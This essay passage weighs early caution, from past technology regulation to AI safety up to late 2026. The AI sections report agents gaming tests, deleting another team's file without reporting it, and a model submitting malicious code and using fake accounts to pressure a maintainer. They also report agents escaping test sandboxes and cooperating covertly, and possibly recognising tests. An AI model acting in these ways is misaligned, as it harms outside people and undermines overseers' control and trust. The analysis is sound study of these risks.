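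Starting in 1992, the FDA charged drug companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. Evidently, much of the harm from delay had come from applications waiting for a reviewer, and that wait did not make the drugs safer.

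### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Individual cases can't show how often early caution turns out to be unnecessary. The European Environment Agency tried to address this in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, contained only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary caution but received none they considered suitable.

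*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner wrote for the second volume, covers 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks, but most of the cases came from a few books. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. For that evidence, they relied on international scientific reviews where possible, then national ones, then journal articles.

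| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power in the United States |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
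| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most harmful of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came, and the government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably about the same amount on the lawsuits.

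The sweetener saccharin carried a warning label from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't matter in people. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra corn to guard against a blight that did far less damage than they expected. The FDA approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food for almost twenty years, although reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat.

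Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review does show that many accusations of overreaction were wrong. For example, one book on their list of sources had dismissed the destruction of the ozone layer. But their count of four false alarms depends heavily on how 32 unsettled cases turn out. Among the settled cases, 28 dangers were real and four were not, so one in eight was a false alarm. If none of the unsettled risks turned out to be real and governments had acted on all of them, 36 of the 64 cases would be false alarms, more than half.

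The classification first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that it labelled some risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and disputed statistical links as proven causes. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, complained in an article on Cambridge Network that the confidence threshold depended on the researchers' own judgement.

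Counting a warning only if a government acted on it also misses some of the harm that warnings can cause. The autism scare over the MMR vaccine doesn't count, because no health agency withdrew the vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Yet the scare frightened parents in Britain, and fewer of them had their children vaccinated.

A more basic problem is that the 88 cases are measures that someone alleged were mistaken, not a random sample of all precautionary measures, so they can't show how many of those measures were mistaken. A ban can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that it is unnecessary. And a count gives the corn planting the same weight as the flu vaccine. In work that the National Academies discuss, Talbot Page argued in 1978 that a decision depends on how probable each kind of error is and how much harm it would do. If missing a real danger does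 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth acting whenever the probability of danger is above about 5%, and the policy could be right even if most alarms were false.

### Four features that made a difference

The cases differ in whether anyone understood how the harm would happen, how many people had to cooperate, what could replace the restricted technology, and whether people could reverse the precaution.

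| Case | Known mechanism | Few actors to persuade | Available substitute | Reversible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Plausible but unproven | Yes, a small field with one main funder | Partly, weakened bacteria | Yes |
| Nuclear secrecy | Yes | Yes, but in several countries | No | Yes, but publication was not |
| Ozone layer | Yes | A limited number of producers, but many governments | Yes, within years | Yes |
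| Nuclear power | Yes, but with disputed odds | No | Mostly coal, which was worse | Slowly |
| Thalidomide | No | Yes, one company | Yes, other sedatives | Yes |
| Swine flu vaccination | Yes, but the forecast was wrong | No, 200 million people | Yes, a vaccine stockpile | No, once people had the injection |

Understanding how a technology causes harm seems to matter least. Kelsey stopped thalidomide without knowing how it harmed a fetus, because the law let her demand better evidence. Szilárd failed even though he understood the chain reaction. Understanding the mechanism mattered more for the ozone layer, where dozens of governments had to accept restrictions on a profitable industry. Overall, these cases weaken the objection that nobody can regulate AI before understanding exactly how it might cause a catastrophe, at least for rules that only require evidence of safety.

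Having few people to persuade helps only if nearly all of them agree or someone can compel the rest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases, including Szilárd's and Asilomar, that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. Self-governance was more likely in small fields where the risk was obvious, journals or respected scientists supported it, and the government might otherwise step in. Only a few companies build the strongest AI models, but they compete fiercely and work under different governments. Their position is more like that of the physicists in 1939 than that of the biologists who shared a funder.

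The harm from caution depended largely on what people used instead. Patients could take another sedative in place of thalidomide, but cities that didn't build reactors often burned coal. When an AI model is delayed, people can usually use an existing one, so the harm from delay depends on how much the new model could do that the existing one can't.

Precautions that could be reversed, as Collingridge recommended, limited the damage when the fear was wrong. The NIH could relax its guidelines as evidence arrived because they were conditions on grants, not laws. In 1976 one government adviser suggested making the flu vaccine but storing it until the epidemic appeared. Supporters of immediate vaccination feared that distributing it then would take too long, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have preserved most of the protection and spared the people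 who fell ill after an injection they turned out not to need.

A measure that is formally reversible may still last for years. The saccharin warning, for example, stayed on American products until 2000. Giving a measure an expiry date would be more reliable than a commitment to review it. The European Commission advises that precautionary measures should be open to review as new evidence arrives, but Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European laws and court decisions and found that legislators did not follow the Commission's guidance consistently.

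### Limits of the comparison

Half a dozen cases can't prove that these features cause success. Anyone who knows how the stories ended can find features that fit, and a different choice of cases might suggest others. Famous cases are also unusual, because people remember terrible, visible harms like those of thalidomide more readily than medicines that companies abandoned because approval would have taken too long.

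Nobody can observe what would have happened without early caution, so the estimates for the ozone layer and nuclear power come from models. Thalidomide allows the best comparison, because some countries sold the drug while the United States did not. But a fair test of the FDA's caution also has to include the heart drugs it delayed.

The record of earlier technologies is least informative about human extinction, the danger that most worries advocates of long-term AI safety. Governments that ignored the warnings about CFCs for a decade could still repair most of the damage, and thalidomide's German maker could still withdraw the drug after four years on sale. Historians can study only catastrophes that people survived, so past cases will tend to make waiting look safer than it would be if one mistake could kill everyone.

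## What early caution has done for AI so far

Since about 2015, researchers have predicted faults in AI systems and worked on tools to deal with them, and companies have promised to hold back if the danger grew. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to judge how well these predictions, tools and promises had turned out.

### Five problems foreseen in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident, meaning harm that its designers didn't intend. They thought extreme scenarios such as superintelligence often made the discussion needlessly speculative, so they used the example of an office-cleaning robot instead.

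| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees one |
| Too little oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Unsafe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

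They expected these problems to grow as systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complicated settings and acted with less supervision. Only a fairly sophisticated agent can game its reward in a dangerous way, which they thought might explain why so few people had studied the subject.

### How often agents cheat

All three changes have happened, and some of the predicted accidents have followed. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent made the same mistake as the cleaning robot that breaks the vase. Asked to free up space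 in a shared file store, it deleted a large file that another team was still using and then filed no report.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each one's results over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
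| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating. But even at GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate, a company that gave the model a million tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's could expect about 8,000 cases of cheating.

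The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models examined by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get around the rules in its cyber tests. AISI calls this "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The institute worries that cheating makes tests overstate what a model can do, that it misleads users when success is hard to verify, and that more capable models may hide it better.

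The cleaning robot worked alone, but companies now run agents in teams, where faults can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still used it.

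The habit of cheating also carried over to new work. On a new problem with no record to copy from, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A supervisor who catches one agent cheating therefore also has to keep the others from seeing what it did.

Small-scale cheating may also be relevant to larger dangers. According to InternetUA (2026), Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

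### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the same challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

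Most of the trouble came from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts its share at nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but still considers the incident serious because people increasingly leave such models to do long tasks unsupervised.

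*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

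Part of this fits the 2016 list, since the model pursued a narrow task at the expense of everything around it and behaved on the live internet as if it were in a simulation. But a robot that takes its office habits to a factory doesn't know they could do harm there, whereas Mythos 5 could describe the harm correctly and often attacked anyway. This difference matters for the dispute over power-seeking because Thorstad had drawn some reassurance from GPT-4o's sensible answer to a question about giving people tumours. The AISI experiments show that such an answer is weak evidence of what a model will do.

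The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power for themselves. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task AISI had set, and its usual cyber safeguards were off.

Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI repeated the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised the test. If they recognised it, other reassuring results, including Gray Swan's, may also make models look safer than they are.

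The general warning was ten years old, and Anthropic also had more specific ones. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Before the incidents, the company had described both faults in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, but had not fixed them.

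Other developers have had similar trouble. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and used some deception. The list covers only known cases, so it doesn't show how common such incidents are.

Amodei and colleagues predicted the kinds of fault in AI systems well, though they gave no dates or rates that could have proved them wrong. They also already knew about reward hacking when they made their predictions. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that researchers have long known that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks.

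Their suggested remedies have proved less useful. One was to penalise a robot for gaining influence over its surroundings, so that it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. They recognised that the obvious measure of influence would give a low score to a button that cuts power to a million homes, because the button has only two positions. Developers of large language models mostly use other methods. As Ord's argument about nearsightedness would suggest, people could foresee the problem years ahead but not what form the solution would take.

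### From research to working tools

Training from human feedback, one of the first practical results of safety research, was a way to teach a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in 2017:

1. People look at two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one.
2. A second program learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer.
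3. The first system practises until its behaviour earns high predicted scores.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same technique.

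The method, which safety researchers developed, makes models more helpful and better at refusing dangerous requests. But models learn to satisfy the judge, sometimes without doing the job, a fault that safety researchers had predicted. In an early experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

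Evaluation before release has given companies and governments facts to act on. Gray Swan, for example, publishes safety results for 78 models. But the tests have also created danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems. All four happened during cyber evaluations in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

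One of these cases happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of roughly 141,000 records, had missed some tests. A second search covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand.

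These tests let dangerous models reach real systems while their safeguards were off, so early caution is partly to blame. They also exposed the behaviour before a less careful user could. A test for a dangerous ability therefore needs the kind of containment that biologists agreed on at Asilomar.

The third tool, interpretability, is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break neural networks down into parts that people could understand completely. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had turned to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

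Anthropic is concerned that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity might detect a plan that never appears in the text.

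Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models that customers use, but according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. This is modest progress for about a decade of work, and the original aim of complete understanding remains far off. Still, the work supports Ord's point about lead times, because a company that had begun this research only when written reasoning became unreliable would now have no second way to look for problems.

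### Which promises held

The pause letter of March 2023 did not even restrain everyone who signed it. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

Companies were more willing to make conditional promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar if-then policies.

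| Date | Promise or request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training stronger models | No leading laboratory joined |
| July 2023 | OpenAI to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligence | The team broke up in May 2024, and a departing leader said it had struggled to get computing power |
| September 2023 | Anthropic to add stricter safeguards when a model might help make biological weapons | Kept, in May 2025 |
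| September 2023 | Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Dropped in February 2026 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic to improve its own tests of its weapons safeguards by January 2027 | Kept, in October 2026 |

The last promise in the table shows what has replaced the pledge to pause. Anthropic invites outsiders to look for ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as much as all the outsiders combined, but warned that it had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal three months early. This is progress, but meeting the goal didn't require the company to give up a product or let a rival move ahead.

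### Anthropic's decision and its critics

Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer promises to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. If the most careful developer stops, less careful ones determine how fast AI advances.

Dario Amodei gave a fuller defence in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a developer can build AI responsibly. He said that, in his experience, this works far better when the company is at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, he defended the change to the pause commitment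 as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei also listed sacrifices that Anthropic had made. It had argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. These sacrifices were substantial, and Mowshowitz agrees that they hurt the company, although he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

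Calvin's complaints were just as specific. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed the summer's hacking incidents on a faulty set-up rather than the model's goals, a claim Anthropic later withdrew. Amodei considered the business decisions ordinary but accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better.

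On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories objected to Anthropic warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker. Pinker has long doubted that superintelligence is a threat, so fear of extinction was not the only reason people signed. By 24 November, the organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures.

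Both sides could be right, because Amodei compares Anthropic with its rivals and the critics compare it with what the danger requires. But the critics have the stronger argument about the pledge itself. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition intensified. Kaplan's reason may be a good one, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. Outsiders have reason to expect the next such promise to last only until a rival makes it too damaging to keep.

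### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since run such training without a live internet connection, and a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios had reported an earlier pause in August, when OpenAI stopped some of its trial-and-error training for two weeks.

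OpenAI's eleven-day halt shows that a leading company can stop while its rivals carry on. But stopping for eleven days puts little at risk for a company whose lead, by Bostrom's estimate, is a few months. OpenAI also had a specific fault to fix and could tell when it had fixed it, whereas nobody has comparable criteria for ending a pause over whether a superintelligence would be safe. Because OpenAI was responding to an incident, the halt is better evidence that companies react to accidents than that they prevent them.

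### Did safety work speed up the race?

The strongest objection to early caution is that the people who worried most about AI helped to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was already describing AI as the greatest risk of the century. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Concern about AI risk led Open Philanthropy to give OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety left to found Anthropic, which became a strong competitor to OpenAI.

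Safety research also improved AI products. Training on human feedback, a safety technique, helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, an assistant that millions of people wanted to use. ChatGPT is the most likely explanation for the surge in AI funding in 2023, so the technique probably contributed to the boom that safety researchers now want to slow.

Defenders reply that others would have built the same systems with less care. Others probably would have built them anyway, but some of them later. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. But it hadn't released that chatbot to the public, and it hurried out a competitor within months of ChatGPT's success.

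The evidence for greater care is mixed. In Gray Swan's comparison, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. But Google DeepMind also grew out of worry about AI, and one of its models came last. Mythos 5, from the company most closely associated with safety, was the most aggressive model AISI tested. A founder's concern about extinction seems to be a poor predictor of how a company's models behave ten years later.

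The models of delay give a rough way to weigh the two effects. Suppose the safety-minded laboratories brought dangerous AI forward by two years. If safety research lowers the risk by about 10% a year, those two years would have cut it by about 19%, and the laboratories' greater care would have to reduce the risk by at least as much to make up for the lost time. If research lowers the risk by only about 2% a year, as McAleese guesses, their care would need to reduce it by only 4%.

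Defenders of the laboratories may prefer the lower rate, but if two years of research would have achieved so little, research in general is a weak reason for early caution. They can reply, as Amodei does, that safety research becomes productive only once powerful models exist to study. That would justify building such models early and then studying them for a long time, but competition has so far prevented that long study.

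### What would have happened anyway

Early caution deserves less credit for work that others would have paid for anyway. Customers want assistants that follow instructions and agents that don't fake their results, so companies would probably have developed something like training from human feedback, and reduced cheating, even if nobody had worried about catastrophe. Concern about safety may only have sped up these improvements.

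Warnings about severe harm are largely why governments and companies have tested whether models help with biological weapons, publicly disclosed embarrassing incidents, and spent years on interpretability research with no product in sight. Few customers would have paid for this work. The warnings are also largely why SB 53 and similar laws passed. Early caution deserves credit for these results, but also part of the blame for the models that got loose during tests and for any acceleration of the AI race.

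Early caution can't yet be credited with preventing a catastrophe. For most of the past decade, no AI system could have caused one, however careless its developers were. No model took over even a small simulated company network unaided until April 2026, so caution about such systems could have made the difference only in the few months since then.
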